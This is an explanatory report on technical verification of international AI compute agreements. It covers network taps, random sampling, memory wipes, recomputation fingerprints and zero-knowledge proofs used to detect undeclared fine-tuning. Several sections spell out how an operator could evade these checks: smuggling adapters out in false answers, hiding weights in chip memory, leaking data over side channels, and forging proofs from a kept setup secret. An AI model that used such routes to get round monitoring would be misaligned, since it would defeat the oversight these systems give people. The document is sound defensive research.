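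Naci Cankaya of MIRI describes a detailed version in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft open to corrections. The draft assumes that the prover and verifier are rival states that have the world's best hackers and collude with their own companies. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) also makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions, because an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can verify it.

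### From network tap to verdict

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable, usually without disturbing it. Stock exchanges use taps to keep records, and telephone companies use them for lawful interception. Cankaya would divide a data center's inference chips into pods of perhaps a few hundred and tap the link that carries prompts in and answers out. The tap hashes each group of packets without interpreting the data and sends the verifier only the hashes. The prover keeps the data and writes a manifest, a list of what each run of hashes represents, such as one answer to one customer.

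Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover must bring the matching data to a sealed evaluation facility inside the data center. Computers there check the data against the hashes, load the declared weights and repeat the computation. If the output matches, they check that the weights are on the permitted list and that the type of work was permitted. By default, the verifier learns only that the chosen hashes passed.

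The prover commits to the records before it knows which ones the verifier will draw, so it can't prepare only those. If the data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the prover fails the check. If the recomputed output differs from the recorded one, the two sides have to investigate, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. Different chips also round numbers differently, which makes it harder to decide what counts as a match.

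This method is better than compute accounting at detecting small fine-tunes. If the operator uses the fine-tuned model to answer requests, its answers will differ from those of the registered weights, and the verifier needs to sample only one differing answer to detect the change.

### Who has to trust what

According to Cankaya, nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya therefore avoids digital parts that both sides must trust. Instead, each side relies on its own equipment and checks what the other side's equipment sends out.

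| Component | Who relies on it | What protects the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Verifier | The prover gets a copy of everything they send and recomputes the hashes |
| Gateway that re-sends outgoing signals, removing any hidden ones | Prover | The verifier compares what it sent with what the gateway passed on |
| Fiber splitters, one-way links and enclosures | Both | Both sides can inspect them, and they contain no digital logic |
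| Computers in the evaluation facility | One each for the prover, the verifier and a third party | No result leaves unless the computers agree |
| AI chips that repeat the computation | Nobody | They receive the inputs but not the claimed output, so they can't simply copy it |
| Manifest | Nobody | The evaluation facility checks it against the recorded data |

All of this depends on physical security. Someone has to watch who enters the building and what they touch, check that the taps' cables stay in place, and inspect components chosen at random. Cankaya thinks tamper-evident seals are useful but expects guards, cameras or sensors to remain necessary for the foreseeable future.

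The evaluation facility is the most sensitive part because the verifier's computers handle the prover's weights and customers' data there. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. A verifier's computer could leak one bit at a time by deliberately returning wrong results, so the prover and verifier would have to agree on a maximum fault rate. The facility might need only three server racks, which are much easier to guard than a whole data center.

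Cryptographic proofs could eventually replace the facility, and the verifier's computers would then never need to handle the prover's data. Cankaya calls such proofs a tentative plan B. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes recent work on proofs that a committed model produced a given response.

### How many records to check

Repeating every computation would take at least as much work as the original, so the verifier checks a sample. If it draws a share s of the records at random, the probability that it misses all of k false ones is

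(1 − s)^k

The table gives the results for s = 0.1%. The middle column shows how much data an operator could move out of a pod in false answers of about 1,000 tokens (4 kilobytes) each.

| False answers | Data they could carry | Chance of drawing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 KB | 1% |
| 100 | 400 KB | 10% |
| 1,000 | 4 MB | 63% |
| 3,000 | 12 MB | 95% |
| 100,000 | 400 MB | practically 100% |

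An adapter with 200 million weights takes up 400 megabytes, so the verifier would almost certainly catch an operator moving it this way. If the operator could compress it 100-fold, the chance of catching them would fall to 63%. A full set of 70 billion weights would fill 35 million answers.

These figures assume records of roughly equal size. If a whole adapter left the pod as one 400-megabyte record, the verifier would have only a 0.1% chance of drawing it. The verifier should therefore sample by amount of data rather than number of records. Cankaya leaves open how much data each hash should cover.

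The formula also assumes that recomputation detects every false record in the sample. If it detected only half, the chance of catching at least one of 3,000 false answers would fall from 95% to 78%.

The same arithmetic applies to an operator who serves customers with a fine-tuned model. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips answer about 17 billion requests a day, or 85,000 per chip, based on the compute a 13-billion-parameter model uses. With a 70-billion-parameter model, each chip would answer perhaps 16,000 a day. An eight-chip server would then produce 3,000 answers in about 35 minutes, and the verifier would have a 95% chance of sampling at least one of them. Fine-tuning the model would have taken the same server about four hours.

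The large case produces far more evidence if spread over many pods. Its 1.8 trillion generated tokens would make up 1.8 billion answers, nearly all from weights that training had already changed. If those answers crossed the taps, the verifier would almost certainly catch one even if it sampled only one record in 100 million.

A random sample can also limit how many records across the whole site are likely to be false. If a share p of the records is false, n random checks miss all the false ones with probability (1 − p)^n. If 3,000 checks find no false records, the verifier can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of records are false, regardless of how many records there are. This is enough to rule out widespread cheating, but at a site with 10,000 chips, 0.1% would be some 160,000 answers a day. If only 3,000 answers a day were false, the verifier would need about 160,000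 checks to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

That many checks would still be affordable, at 0.1% of the site's work, or 1% if the verifier's equipment needs ten times as much computing power to repeat each answer. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a system only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Sampling also makes cryptographic proofs, which take a lot of computing power, more practical. In Cankaya's example, 100 of the 200,000 chips could make about 11,000 proofs a day. If none revealed a violation, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules.

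False alarms may be harder to manage than the cost. If one honest record in a million failed because of a hardware or software fault, 160,000 daily checks would produce a false alarm about every six days. Treating every failure as cheating would soon wreck the agreement, but a cheater could blame faults for real violations if the verifier dismissed them all. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are common. Cankaya also proposes that the two sides agree on a procedure for revealing more data step by step until they know the cause of a failure, but nobody has yet designed one.

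The detection rate needed to deter cheating depends on the penalty. Cankaya, like Shavit, assumes a prover who wants to avoid getting caught. The risk of detection deters this prover when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the expected gain from cheating. At a 1% chance, the penalty would have to be more than 100 times the expected gain.

### What the chips hold in memory

Taps record only traffic that crosses a pod's boundary, and a small fine-tuning run fits inside one pod. An operator could load training data under a false label, train an adapter and leave it in the chips' memory. Until the adapter left the pod or began to affect the model's answers, the taps would record no traffic that could only have come from training. If the verifier's sample missed the incoming data, the finished adapter might go undetected for weeks.

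The pod would answer fewer requests while it trained, so Cankaya suggests comparing its declared work with the amount its chips could have done in that time. This is compute accounting for a single pod, and it has the same problem that chips can also sit idle for legitimate reasons.

A memory challenge tests more directly what the pod holds. In one version, the verifier asks for a random piece of the data that should be in memory, such as part of the registered weights, and times the reply. A server reads its own main memory in roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds but takes 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds to fetch data from another server, so in principle the delay would show that the data was somewhere else. Cankaya doesn't know of anyone who has yet used this method over a network to tell one AI server's memory from another's.

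In the other version, the verifier checks that the memory has no room left for anything else. It fills the memory with random data, which can't be compressed, and asks for random pieces of it. To keep a 400-megabyte adapter, a server with eight H100s would have to leave out 0.06% of the data that should fill its 640 gigabytes of chip memory. By the same formula as before, the verifier would need about 4,800 requests to catch this with 95% probability. The verifier must also fill and check the servers' ordinary memory and drives, and the pod must be unable to fetch the missing pieces from other machines.

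Filling the memory also erases whatever was there. If the operator may then load only registered weights, the pod starts again from a known state. Wipes would not stop the small case, which a pod of 128 chips could finish in 14 minutes, but the next wipe would erase the new adapter unless it had already been copied out of the pod. A single pod of 300 chips would need about three months for the large case, so regular wipes would interrupt that run many times.

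The main difficulty with wiping a pod is speed. Cankaya estimates that wiping its chip and main memory would take tens of minutes, and that wiping its built-in drives would take hours. In an early test by Amodo, wiping a whole rack took about a day and apparently left more than 100 terabytes of drive space untouched. If the drives were outside the rack, a wipe might take about 43 minutes, so wiping daily would take up 3% of the pod's time.

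*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes wipes every few minutes, to erase new versions of a model before the operator can finish uploading them to the servers that use them. Under the network limit of 1 megabyte per second discussed earlier, an uncompressed adapter would take 6.7 minutes to send, so wipes would have to be that frequent, but all the reported wiping times are much longer than a few minutes.

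Data could also leave without passing through a tap, for example by radio or along a power line. Cankaya considers it realistic to use jamming and filters to keep such leaks below kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, sending the adapter would take 37 days and sending the full 70 billion weights would take 35 years. This defense is therefore strong against large files, but it is fairly weak against very small ones, because an adapter compressed 100-fold would take about nine hours.

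### Taps among the six layers

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification that work largely independently. The first uses functions built into AI chips, such as attestation, the second uses network taps, and the third uses analog sensors. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. Baker and colleagues argue that any one layer, fully implemented, could verify compliance alone, and that several together would reinforce each other.

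Cankaya's design belongs to the second layer. It could verify that work is declared accurately and follows the rules. With memory checks, it could also verify that known data centers do no large undeclared work. It can't find unknown data centers, a problem Cankaya leaves outside the draft.

That gap could be large. The AI Futures Project estimates that the unmonitored share of the world's computing power might be as low as 0.1%, at the optimistic end of its range. If the world had 10 million H100-equivalents, as in Shavit's example, that share would be 10,000 chips, enough to finish the large case in about three days. A violator could also train on hidden chips and use monitored ones to generate attempts for reinforcement learning. But the taps would record each updated set of weights or adapter going in, and the attempts would no longer match the registered weights.

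### How much of it exists

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, part of its *AI 2040* scenario, would rely on a system of this kind. The plan recommends an international deal to slow the race to superintelligence. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to such a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. The plan would use taps, recomputation, memory wipes and bandwidth limits between racks to check that data center racks run only approved software and weights. It also calls for AI research to be public, so leaks of research methods would matter less than Cankaya assumes.

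Amodo, which is prototyping taps and recomputation, graded 17 areas of engineering work that the approach needs. It rated only four as active, including methods for comparing a recomputed answer with the original, and most of the others as not started or not on track. It listed work on the new taps as not started, the security of the recomputation servers as not on track, and memory wipes as uncertain.

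Cankaya's own list of open problems includes two components the design needs. Engineers know how to hash traffic at full network speed, but Cankaya knows of no commercial product that does it with the simple, fixed circuits the design requires. Nobody has built the required filter for hidden signals in network traffic with such circuits either.

Some of the software exists as an open-source prototype called Fides. It commits to a record of a chip's activity, reveals a sample chosen afterwards and keeps a signed log of the results. In its demonstration, a device runs one undeclared training step during each period of declared inference. The sample has about a 46% chance of exposing the step in any one period, and a more than 99.7% chance of exposing at least one over ten periods. But Fides simulates the activity records and is not connected to real chips or network traffic. It shows that the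 record-keeping works, while six of Amodo's 17 strands, including the taps, are entirely physical.

The field is growing. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a verification workshop in May 2026, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). But *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training signed today would therefore probably require data centers to shut down, with inspectors and satellites confirming the shutdown, until working verification tools allowed them to restart.

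*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is more optimistic about timing. It estimates that measures such as frequent wipes might take about a year to implement, and that any one of them would probably make training with current algorithms infeasible. Developing new algorithms that work under these limits might take at least another year, unless AI greatly accelerates the research. These are one writer's estimates, and the estimate for new algorithms looks especially uncertain now that AI does a growing share of AI research.

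### Inference only, or permitted training too

The system's designers must decide whether monitored chips may train at all. Inference-only verification would establish that the chips only run permitted models, which rules out all fine-tuning on them, however small or harmless. Training verification would allow some training and check that it stays within agreed limits, such as a FLOP cap. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) notes that interest in putting inference first is growing and that *AI 2040* explicitly proposes starting there and adding verified training later.

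The engineering is easier if monitoring starts with inference. Pods that only run inference can be small, and their taps need to handle only modest traffic. To monitor training, Cankaya's approach would need either a perimeter around the whole cluster or taps on the very fast links between chips, and those taps could probably record only random samples. In another note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya says it is still unresolved whether splitters can work on those links and suggests beginning with an inference-only demonstration.

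Inference is also easier to define. Anyone with the registered weights, the approved software and the prompt can reproduce an answer, so a verifier could limit how much input and computation any single output may depend on. For a 70-billion-parameter model, processing 10,000 tokens takes about 1.4e15 FLOP, while the weights produced in the small fine-tuning case depend on 4.2e19 FLOP, or 30,000 times as much. The gap is narrower for tiny fine-tunes. The two-minute fine-tune of an 8-billion-parameter model takes only about three times as much computation as a single million-token request to the same model, so a limit high enough to allow that request might not exclude the fine-tune.

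A pause on training would cost companies less if they could keep serving customers during it. *notes on software based compute usage verification*, from December 2025, suggests that governments might then need less political will to agree to a pause. The same post raises the objection that a model may already be powerful enough to be dangerous to run, either because people misuse it or because the model itself has harmful aims.

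In a post dated December 1, 2026, Lui objects to staking most of the field's technical and political effort on inference-only verification, but doesn't call such work useless. Lui argues that training verification has the advantage that some training could continue, but describes it as arguably more demanding and doesn't urge researchers to rush into it.

If the estimates are right that post-training and reinforcement learning now take 55% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute, an inference-only rule would forbid most of what those companies' chips do. It would also stop fine-tuning that repairs a safety flaw or adapts a model for a hospital. Companies and governments might resist such a rule even if compliance could be verified well.

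A ban on training may also be less effective than it seems. Lifland, a co-author of *Plan A*, argues that if researchers keep finding better methods during the ban, the unused improvements will accumulate and could cause a sudden jump when training resumes. Lifland therefore prefers to cap the compute spent on AI research, perhaps at 10%. Because this cap allows some training, auditors must be able to tell permitted work from forbidden work.

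Inference-only verification closely matches an agreement that forbids any change to a named model, at least on monitored chips. It would be far too strict for an agreement with a compute cap, such as the draft treaty's 1e23 FLOP for post-training. It could still serve as a first stage there, with fine-tuning confined to a few separate clusters under closer inspection. The verifier would then need a way to approve the weights those clusters produce before the inference pods load them.

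## Checking that answers come from the registered weights

Before the inference pods load a new model, the developer has to register its weights by filing their hash with an auditor or treaty body. At one gigabyte per second, hashing the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-parameter model takes under three minutes, so a lab could easily register every version it plans to use.

Companies often save memory by rounding each weight from 16 bits to 8 or 4, a step known as quantization. The rounded file has a new hash even though nobody fine-tuned the model. The developer would have to register each format separately and let the verifier repeat the rounding to confirm that the rounded file came from approved weights.

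The hash on file doesn't show which weights a server is running or whether an adapter is attached. Attestation would show both if the verifier trusted the chip. Otherwise, the verifier has to test whether the registered weights would have produced the server's answers.

### Why honest servers disagree

The obvious test, giving the registered model the same prompt and checking for the same answer, can fail even a server that uses the registered weights. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, yet Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial services still give varying answers.

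Rounding can make the same model give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. On an AI chip, the order of addition depends on the hardware, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change which token the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a 235-billion-parameter model answered the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers.

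Software that always adds numbers in the same order removes much of this noise on fixed hardware, so the verifier can demand an exact match. An agreement could require such software on monitored chips. But Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary because real services mix several types of chip and program.

### TOPLOC's fingerprints

One way to tolerate the noise is to compare activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model computes for every token. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) makes a compact fingerprint from the last layer's activations. For every 32 tokens generated, the operator's software picks the 128 largest values, because rounding disturbs large values least.

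TOPLOC saves space by storing a polynomial instead of the values and their positions. It treats each position and value as a point on a graph and finds the polynomial of degree 127 that passes through all 128 points. The polynomial's 128 coefficients take two bytes each, and a number used in the encoding takes two more, so the fingerprint is 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full activations of an 8-billion-parameter model. A site producing 160 million 1,000-token answers a day would need about 1.3 terabytes of storage a day for its fingerprints.

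To check a fingerprint, the verifier runs the registered model over the whole text at once, which is faster than generating it token by token. Ong and colleagues put the speedup at up to 100 times, while Karvonen and colleagues cite 3 to 5 times as typical in practice. The verifier finds its own 128 largest values and uses the polynomial to look up the operator's value at each of those positions.

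The comparison checks each number's exponent, which sets its scale, separately from its mantissa, which holds its digits. The fingerprint fails if too many exponents differ. In the 16-bit format the team mostly used, it also fails if the mantissas of the values with matching exponents differ by more than 10 on average or 8 at the median, on a scale of 128 steps. The largest average mantissa difference between honest runs was 6.3.

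Ong and colleagues tested four models of 8 to 70 billion parameters on 2,000 prompts, generating 2,048 tokens for each. Every fingerprint passed when the verifier used the same model and failed when it used a different one. The method also caught three kinds of hidden instruction added to the prompt, including one to praise tacos. Honest runs passed even when the operator and verifier used different chips.

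Even with no errors on 2,000 test prompts, the true false-alarm rate for one model could statistically be as high as 0.15%. At that rate, a verifier making 160,000 checks a day would face 240 false alarms daily. Ong and colleagues also warn that users might search for prompts that make honest servers fail the check. In an international agreement, such prompts could be used to frame a rival.

They mention fine-tuning as something a dishonest provider might do, but don't test a fine-tuned copy of any model. Two unrelated models are much easier to tell apart than a model and its lightly fine-tuned version. TOPLOC appears to have trouble detecting small changes. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference, and Karvonen and colleagues say TOPLOC's fixed threshold fails to detect small deviations such as quantization.

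Another gap is that a different model could have written the text, since the fingerprint shows only that the registered model processed it. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect a cheaper model choosing the words. The same limitation would apply to a fine-tuned one.

### Checking each choice of token

Karvonen and colleagues address this gap by checking how the operator chose each token. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. In a common sampling method, the software adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest total:

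z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

Here ℓ_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature and g_i is the random number. A seed determines all the random numbers, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce them. An honest operator's results can then differ from the verifier's only because of rounding noise.

The verifier runs the registered model over the finished text and works out which token it would have picked at each position. If t̂ is the verifier's token and t\* is the operator's, the score for that position is

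δ = z(t̂) − z(t\*)

If the tokens match, the score is zero. A tiny positive score means that two tokens were nearly tied and rounding could have changed which one was chosen, but a large score is hard to explain by rounding. The verifier caps extreme scores, averages all the scores over many tokens, and compares the result with a threshold set from honest runs. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens from honest runs matched exactly.

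This method, Token-DiFR, adds no work for the operator because the answer itself is the evidence. Using 300 tokens of output, it distinguished 4-bit quantization from honest inference with an AUC above 0.999, which means that a quantized sample scored higher than an honest one more than 99.9% of the time. A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations and needed only two tokens to do equally well. But like TOPLOC, it can't show which model chose the words.

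Smaller deviations took more evidence to detect. One comparison covered 4-bit quantization, a compressed memory cache, a wrong seed and a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Token-DiFR reliably detected all four within a few thousand tokens. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the temperature change was harder to detect when the honest runs came from two types of chip, because differences between the chips widened the range of normal scores. That wider range could also hide a light fine-tune.

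That comparison allowed a 1% false-alarm rate, which would mean 1,600 false alarms in 160,000 checks. The verifier can reduce the number of false alarms by pooling answers from the same server, since altered weights would affect all of them. Pooling answers from the whole site would work less well, because one server with altered weights among thousands would barely change the average.

A real failure may also have an innocent cause. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's own service that stopped the model from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. This kind of check might have exposed it, but a foreign inspector could easily have mistaken the bug for a hidden model.

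### A single step of fine-tuning

Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on light fine-tuning in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*. They fed models three-token sequences and recorded the logits for every possible next token. Then they altered the models and summed the absolute differences between the old and new logits. One alteration was about the lightest fine-tune possible, a single training step on a single piece of text.

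The table gives the largest difference observed from rounding noise and the smallest observed after each alteration. The alterations were made to a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 3 billion.

| Source of the difference | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding noise, unaltered model | 4.1 | 10.9 |
| One step of fine-tuning | 471 | 1,090 |
| 8-bit quantization | 3,499 | 8,746 |

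Any threshold between 11 and 471 would have separated the fine-tuned models from the unaltered ones without error, and Pal and colleagues recommend 15 to 20. The small case involves far more training than one step, so the test should detect it more easily. An adapter feeds into the same calculation and should also shift the logits, by an amount that depends on how it was trained.

The shift is still very small. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so three sets of logits contain about 385,000 numbers, and a total change of 471 averages about 0.001 per logit. That would rarely change which token the model picks, and honest runs already disagree on up to 2% of tokens. Token-DiFR would therefore probably miss a one-step fine-tune unless it checked a great deal of text. TOPLOC might miss it too, since it has trouble detecting quantization, which moved the logits seven or eight times as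 far.

A verifier that wants to detect light fine-tuning should therefore ask for logits or activations as well as text. It would also have to measure the noise on its own equipment, because Pal and colleagues measured noise by changing how many requests the chip processed at once, and different chips or lower-precision arithmetic could produce more noise.

Pal and colleagues use these differences in a test that a customer could run. The customer mixes three test tokens into an encrypted prompt at random positions, and arranges the prompt so that the test tokens and the real ones don't affect each other. The operator runs the model but can't tell which tokens are which. The customer then compares the logits for the test tokens with a trusted list prepared in advance. With a 100-token prompt, the operator would have a 1 in 177,000 chance of guessing all three positions.

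The test takes almost no computation, but it works only if the operator can run the model on encrypted prompts, which is slow. Pal and colleagues also assume that the weights are public. A trusted party has to prepare the list of correct logits. Sampling needs a separate check because an operator can claim that any token with a nonzero probability came up by chance.

### Proving an answer without revealing the weights

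The verifier needs a copy of the weights to run TOPLOC or DiFR, which is easy to get if the model is open-weight. Checking a model with secret weights would require something like the sealed evaluation facility in Cankaya's design. With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier doesn't need a copy, because the operator can prove that committed weights produced an answer without revealing anything else about them.

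Until recently, such proofs were too slow to be practical for large models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. In November 2026, Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare released FlashProve, a much faster open-source prototype. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token.

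FlashProve works in two phases (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). The operator first publishes a commitment to one exact set of weights. This takes about 39 minutes and covers some 16 million requests. For each request, the operator then produces a proof that the committed model generated those tokens. The technique encodes the record of a computation so that the verifier can detect an error anywhere in it by checking a few random positions. A hash function makes the random choices, so the operator and verifier don't have to exchange messages.

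*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 with 24 processor cores proves about 110 tokens per second. It also reports that the proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.8 megabytes and that the verifier can check it in 17 seconds without a GPU. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve would take about 9 seconds, but it reaches that rate only when it handles requests in batches. At the single-request speed Razzaq reports, a full-length proof takes about a minute.

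Proving an answer still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as generating it, so an operator would prove only a sample. At 110 tokens per second, one H100 could prove about 9,300 full-length requests a day. In about eight hours, it could run the 3,000 random checks that would limit false answers to about 0.1% of the total.

A more demanding schedule of 160,000 checks a day would occupy 17 chips. If the compute required grows with the number of active parameters, as Razzaq's account suggests, a conventional 70-billion-parameter model would need about 70 chips. That is 0.7% of the chips at a 10,000-chip site, within the 1% that Cankaya considers ideal.

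FlashProve should detect any fine-tune or adapter that changes a proved answer. The proof covers a fixed calculation with the committed weights, so if an adapter changed even one token, the operator would have only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof of the altered answer. If the adapter left the answer unchanged, the proof would succeed, but the registered model would have given the same answer. The verifier still has to choose which answers the operator proves. The verifier must also fix the random seed, or the operator could choose among many possible answers.

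This certainty depends on the software being correct. The team used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol accepts only true statements and keeps the weights secret. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the code that runs match exactly, so someone has to compare them by hand.

The prototype also handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, far too few for long documents or for models that reason at length. The startup Attestable announced a system with a 16,000-token window in August 2026 but labeled its benchmarks alpha results, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

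Number formats are another practical obstacle. The FlashProve team proved answers from 4-bit weights but measured the overhead against a server running 8-bit weights. The two versions have different hashes and will sometimes give different answers. An operator would have to serve the same version it proves, and the two sides would need a rule for cases where rounding on the fast server changes a token. Constantin quotes Anthropic's description of the work as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda."

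### Cheaper proofs that check less

Other researchers reduce the work by proving only part of the calculation. *NANOZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer of a model separately. Each proof contains hashes of the activations that enter and leave the layer, and the verifier checks that the output of one layer is the input of the next. On an ordinary processor, proving one layer of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, took 6.3 seconds after setup. Checking the proof took 23 milliseconds.

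A verifier can save work by checking only the layers that most affect the output. Checking half the layers covered 62–86% of the model's sensitivity to changes, by Wang's measure. Wang stresses that this does not guarantee security, because a determined operator could alter the unchecked layers.

Whether the check detects fine-tuning depends on which layers were changed. Full fine-tuning normally changes every layer, so checking any one of them would be enough. An adapter confined to a single layer would pass every time if the verifier never checked that layer. If the verifier instead checked a random half of the layers for each request, it would have a 50% chance of checking the altered layer each time and a 99.9% chance of checking it at least once in ten requests. Wang suggests always checking the most important layers and adding a random selection of the others.

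*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster method. The operator commits to a record of every intermediate value in the calculation, then reveals a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input. The verifier checks only those values. This cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds but gives a weaker guarantee.

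The method's security argument assumes that models that behave differently leave clearly different records. The argument is weakest for a lightly fine-tuned model, which behaves almost like the original on most prompts. The method looks better suited to catching a company that substitutes a cheap model for an expensive one than to enforcing a ban on small fine-tunes.

### What a pass proves

A full zero-knowledge proof that passes verification shows that the registered weights produce the given answer to the given prompt. Statistical checks support the same conclusion with some chance of error. If the verifier samples answers at random, it can extend the conclusion to most, but not all, of a site's answers.

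A pass doesn't show that the registered weights are safe or that nobody fine-tuned them before registration. A developer could remove a model's refusals, register the result and pass every later test. A pass also doesn't show whether the operator runs altered copies elsewhere. Still, proof that the answers came from the approved weights is most of what a verifier needs to check compliance with a rule against changing a deployed model. If the rule permits limited fine-tuning, the verifier also needs evidence of how the new weights differ from the old ones.

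## Proving that a permitted fine-tune stayed within its limits

Evidence that a fine-tune stayed within its limits can be about the change in the weights, the training run that produced that change, or the resulting model's behavior. Prototypes exist for all three kinds of evidence. Most are meant for customers checking a cloud company's work, so the customer is the verifier and the company is the prover.

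### Limits on the size, rank and number of changes

Let ΔW = W′ − W be the change to one block of weights. An agreement could limit its overall size, its rank, or its number of nonzero entries. The usual measure of size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

A limit on a fine-tune's rank, its norm or the number of weights it changes does little to limit the other two. A layer of 8,192 by 8,192 weights has about 67 million entries, but a rank-16 change to it can be written with 262,144 numbers, or 0.39% as many. Adding 0.001 to every weight changes all 67 million entries, yet that change has rank 1 and a Frobenius norm of 8.192. Adding 8.192 to a single weight gives the same rank and norm. If each weight instead moves up or down by 0.001 at random, the norm is still 8.192, but the rank almost certainly rises to the maximum of 8,192.

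Shang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, match each limit to a common way of fine-tuning. LoRA produces low-rank changes, training methods that discourage large updates keep the norm of the change small, and some lightweight methods change only a few entries. An agreement can set a different limit for each part of the model. Shang and Chen suggest first running the permitted kind of fine-tuning several times, then setting the norm limit at two to three times the norm those runs produce.

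The system also allows a chain of proofs, each comparing a model with the version before it. Ten updates of rank 16 could add up to a change of rank 160, so an agreement to limit the total change should require a proof comparing each version with the original.

### Succinct model difference proofs

In Shang and Chen's method, called succinct model difference proofs, the prover publishes commitments to the old and new weights. The method assumes that the first commitment is to the approved original, but doesn't otherwise assume that the prover is honest.

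To prove a limit on the number of changed entries, the prover commits to a hidden list of the changes and proves that the list is short enough. To test whether the list is complete, the prover multiplies every weight by a random number it could not choose and adds up the results.

Suppose a layer has three weights, 5, 3 and 8, and the prover declares that only the second changed, from 3 to 4. If each weight is multiplied by a random number, here 7, 2 and 9, and the results are added, the total should rise from 113 to 115. If the prover also changed the third weight from 8 to 6, the new total is 97, which reveals the extra change. In the real proof the totals stay hidden, and zero-knowledge proofs show that they follow from the committed weights. Shang and Chen put the chance of missing an undeclared change below one in 10 billion.

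The rank proof turns the entries of ΔW into the coefficients of a polynomial in two variables. If the rank is at most r, the polynomial splits into r products:

Σ ΔW_ij xⁱ yʲ = f₁(x)g₁(y) + … + f_r(x)g_r(y)

The prover commits to all the f's and g's before learning the random point (x, y) at which the verifier will test the equation. It then reveals the value of each polynomial at that point. For rank 16, the verifier needs only 34 values, regardless of the layer's size. If the true rank is higher, no choice of f's and g's makes the two sides equal everywhere, and the chance that they agree at a random point is negligible.

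Because the equation has to hold exactly, rounding could make a compliant fine-tune fail the check. When a developer merges an adapter into 16-bit weights, rounding leaves tiny errors throughout the layer, so the weight change ΔW usually has a much higher rank than the adapter. An agreement could avoid this by requiring developers to keep adapters in separate registered files, where the dimensions of the stored matrices already limit the rank.

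To bound the Frobenius norm of ΔW, the prover adds up the matrix's entries with random plus and minus signs, and repeats this many times. Each total is typically about as large as the norm. The prover then shows that every total is below a threshold.

This is the weakest of the three proofs. Shang and Chen report that it rejects any change more than 10% over the limit, but that does not follow from the test they describe. With their limit of 0.05, and assuming the unspecified constant in their formula is one, the test uses about 8,300 totals and has a threshold nearly eight times the limit. It would have an even chance of rejecting a change only if the change were about twice the permitted size. A proof about the average of the squared totals would be far more sensitive and could measure the norm to within about 2%. Shang and Chen also define the limit partly in terms of the spectral norm,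 which for a layer of this size can be as little as one-ninetieth of the Frobenius norm. An agreement should specify the Frobenius norm, since that is what the random totals measure.

Shang and Chen tested the system on a language model with 7 billion parameters, an image model and a small six-layer network. For the language model, one Nvidia A100 chip took 8.2 minutes to produce a proof of 3.8 megabytes, which the verifier could check in about a third of a second. A general-purpose proof of the same claim would exceed a gigabyte. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of weights, a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 82 minutes. Proving time doesn't depend on the length of the training run, so the small and large cases would take equally long to prove.

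The rank proof also depends on a setup step that uses a secret number. Anyone who kept that number could forge proofs, which would be a serious problem between rival states. Shang and Chen note that other commitment schemes need no secret setup, but their proofs are larger and slower to check.

### Proving the training run

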